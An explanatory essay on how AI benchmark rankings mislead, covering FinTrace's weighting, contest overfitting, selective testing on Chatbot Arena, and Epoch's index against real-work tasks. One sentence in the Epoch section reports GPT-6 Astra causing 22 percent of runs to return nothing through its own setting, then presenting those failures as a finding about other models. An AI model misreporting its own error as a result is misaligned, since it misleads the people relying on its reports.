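Operators add tests to an index to cover more abilities, but more diverse tests make the ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, start from Arrow's theorem, the result about voting systems that also underlies Pavão's warning that no aggregation rule has every desirable property. They measured existing collections of tests and found that the more the tests disagreed about the order of models, the more the overall ranking moved after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding an irrelevant model.

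The five-test example shows why. If A had beaten B on all five tests, no third model could have changed their order, but four of the five tests would have been unnecessary for comparing the two. A user learns something new about A from the last two tests, but those tests also make its rank uncertain. An operator could get a very stable ranking by filling the index with near-copies of one test.

A ranking that hardly changes may therefore mean that one model is better at everything, or that the tests all measure much the same thing. *FinTrace* is a useful example because its ranking passed several stability checks and its published results are detailed enough to show why.

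### FinTrace: a ranking that barely moves

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models answer financial questions when they have to fetch the data themselves. The models had 800 questions to answer and 247 tools for looking up data such as share prices and company accounts. Each model received nine scores. Three were calculated by formula and measure whether the model called the right tools, whether it took more steps than a reference solution, and whether it repeated itself. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, awarded the other six on a scale from 1 to 5, including one for whether the final answer was correct. The overall score is the mean of all nine.

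Cao and colleagues then recalculated the ranking with each metric left out in turn, with the groups of metrics weighted equally, and with the median in place of the mean. The lowest Kendall's tau between a new ranking and the official one was 0.974, which means that only one of the 78 pairs among the thirteen models changed order. The same three models always filled the top three places. By comparison, AssetOpsBench's weight sweep typically reversed 11 of 55 pairs.

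The models were much further apart, with overall scores ranging from 0.788 for Claude Opus 4.6 down to 0.412 for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B. A model that did well on one of the metrics scored by the judge also usually did well on the others. Dropping one of the nine metrics could therefore hardly change the ranking.

But a user who wants correct answers would not choose the top-ranked model. GPT-5.4 scored highest for correctness, with 3.00 out of 5 against 2.65 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet it finished third overall, behind both of them. OpenAI's open model OSS-120B was sixth on correctness but 11th overall. Ranking the 13 models on correctness alone reverses the official order of 12 pairs and leaves two pairs tied, which gives a tau of 0.67.

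The official checks could not have revealed this, because they all kept correctness as a small part of the total. If the other eight metrics are weighted equally, GPT-5.4 passes Claude Sonnet 4.6 when correctness has about 25 percent of the weight, and passes Claude Opus 4.6 at about 48 percent. The official weight is 11 percent. An investor might reasonably care more about correctness than about the other metrics combined, since a good sequence of look-ups is of little use if the answer is wrong. A company that had to audit how the model reached its answers might prefer the official weights.

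The total also rewards doing very little. Qwen-3.5-9B got full marks for taking few steps and for not repeating itself, because it hardly called any tools. Those two metrics supplied more than half of its total. The published totals follow from dividing the marks out of 5 by 5, so even the lowest possible mark earns 0.2. A program that made one useless call, stopped, and received the lowest mark on everything else would score

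(1 + 1 + 0 + 6 × 0.2)/9 = 0.36,

not far below Qwen's 0.41. This quirk left the top of the ranking alone, but it compresses the scale at the bottom.

The reference solutions raise a more serious question about validity. Cao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt every question, and a language model chose the best of the three attempts. Experts then reviewed the chosen solutions and had the errors corrected. All three models were also among the models tested. A model whose attempt became the reference is likely to call similar tools when tested, which raises its score for choosing the right ones. Reweighting the metrics can't reveal this bias, because it is in the reference solutions themselves.

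Two other checks address validity. The original judge was a Claude model marking other Claude models, so the researchers replaced it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a different company. Only two pairs of models changed places, but one was GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were 0.003 apart under the new judge, so second place is uncertain. Six people also marked 90 solutions from three models without knowing which model had produced each one, and they put the three in the same order as the official ranking. This is good evidence that the marks are meaningful to human readers. However, the three models were ranked third, sixth and ninth, so this check could not confirm the order of the top models.

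### When the hidden tasks are different

Another way to test an index is to give the same models tasks their developers did not know about, as the organisers of a fine-tuning contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference did. Fine-tuning means training an existing language model a little further, usually to improve it at particular kinds of task. Entrants had to start from an openly available model and could use one graphics chip for one day.

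The contest had an open stage with known tasks, many of them from HELM, and a closed stage with tasks entrants had not seen. In *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues found that the top-performing models had overfitted significantly to the known benchmarks, so their scores on those tasks overstated how well they would do on new ones. The winning teams used standard software and put most of their effort into choosing and cleaning their training data.

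This result is much worse than Kaggle's, but a Kaggle private leaderboard only adds more examples of the same task. The closed stage of the fine-tuning contest used different tasks, so it tested whether a model had become more capable or only better prepared for the earlier tests. A user who wants a general assistant needs to know this, and a private set of similar questions doesn't show it.

The drop in scores from known to hidden tasks may reflect overfitting, harder hidden tasks, or both. The cleanest way to separate them would be to test the original models, before fine-tuning, on both sets of tasks. If a fine-tuned model gained ten points over its starting model on the known tasks and two on the hidden ones, most of the gain was specific to the known tasks.

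### Chatbot Arena: choosing which model to enter

Chatbot Arena avoids fixed questions altogether. Visitors to its website type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings, in such a way that a model with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A 30-point lead corresponds to winning about 54 percent of the time. Since new requests arrive constantly, a developer can't memorise them all in advance.

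A developer can still choose which model to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues report that a few companies could test many variants of a model privately on the Arena and publish only the best one's rating. They identify 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. A company can use this data to learn what visitors ask and which answers they like.

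Publishing only the best of many results tends to overstate a model's rating, an effect known as the winner's curse. If 27 variants were equally good, the top scorer would be expected to land about two standard errors above its true rating. With a standard error of 10 points, that is about 20 extra points, enough to make an even match look like a 53 percent win rate. Private testing therefore matters a good deal when several models are nearly level, as they often are at the top, but little when one is far ahead.

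The Arena's operators disputed the study's analysis and conclusions. They said that they invited every developer to submit models for testing, and that a developer who chose to submit more was not treating the others unfairly. They also saw no sense in listing ratings for models that the public could not use.

The operators have a point, because trying variants and releasing the best is ordinary product development. If the variants really differ, the company will often select a better model, and its higher rating is deserved. Still, giving every company the same permission to test doesn't make the published ratings equally reliable, because luck inflates the best of 27 ratings more than it inflates a single rating. Rating the released model only on new votes would remove this inflation. But votes are only a proxy for usefulness, and a company that has learned through repeated testing to produce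 the style of answer Arena visitors prefer will keep its advantage with new visitors, whether or not its answers are more accurate.

### Epoch's index and real work

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Models do not all take the same tests, so Epoch can't simply average their scores. Instead, it estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, which together predict the model's score:

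expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The constant a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. This method lets Epoch compare a new model with an old one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities.

Epoch's own breakdowns show how rough that assumption is. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer can therefore infer little from a two-point lead on the index. The scores also shift. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the same two models 169 and 166.

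In the autumn of 2026 Epoch compared its index with a very different test, made up of its own staff's work. The October round gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. Epoch graded the results by the criteria it would use for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with about 65 percent each.

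A score of 65 percent did not mean that about two thirds of the work was done. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these tasks if an employee had submitted them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An error like that can make a report unusable no matter how many other requirements it meets.

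Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The two models in the title roughly tied at the top of the capabilities index, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on the hand-graded work tasks.

The most likely reason the index missed this gap is that benchmark designers favour questions a computer can mark. In the October round, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed judgement, such as deciding which experiment would be informative. If two models differ mainly in judgement, averaging their scores over dozens of automatically marked tests may not reveal the difference.

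The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence on these tasks. In a set of 11 tasks, like October's, one model would lead by an average of 18 points if it met every requirement on two tasks where the other met none, and the two tied on the rest. A paired test would find a 17-point lead significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the task-by-task differences between the models had a standard deviation below about 25 points. Tasks in the same area probably resemble each other, so the real sample may be closer to five areas than to 11 tasks, in which case the standard deviation would have to be below about 14 points. Each model also attempted each task only once, so a single unlucky run counts in full.

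Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the results. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce acceptable basic charts in one try, Epoch dropped that task from the set and began to automate part of the work. Dropping tasks that models can do makes sense for tracking what is left to automate, but it partly explains why no model meets the standard on any task.

A larger test of professional work ranks the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. If results varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of an average would be about 1.7 points with 206 tasks and 7.5 points with 11 tasks. The larger test is therefore more precise, but it measures different work. Its designers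 chose the fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate.

Epoch's result shows that two models with the same index are not necessarily interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that Claude Fable 5.2 is better for office work in general. A law firm choosing between the two would learn more by testing both several times on each of a few dozen of its own past cases and having its lawyers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
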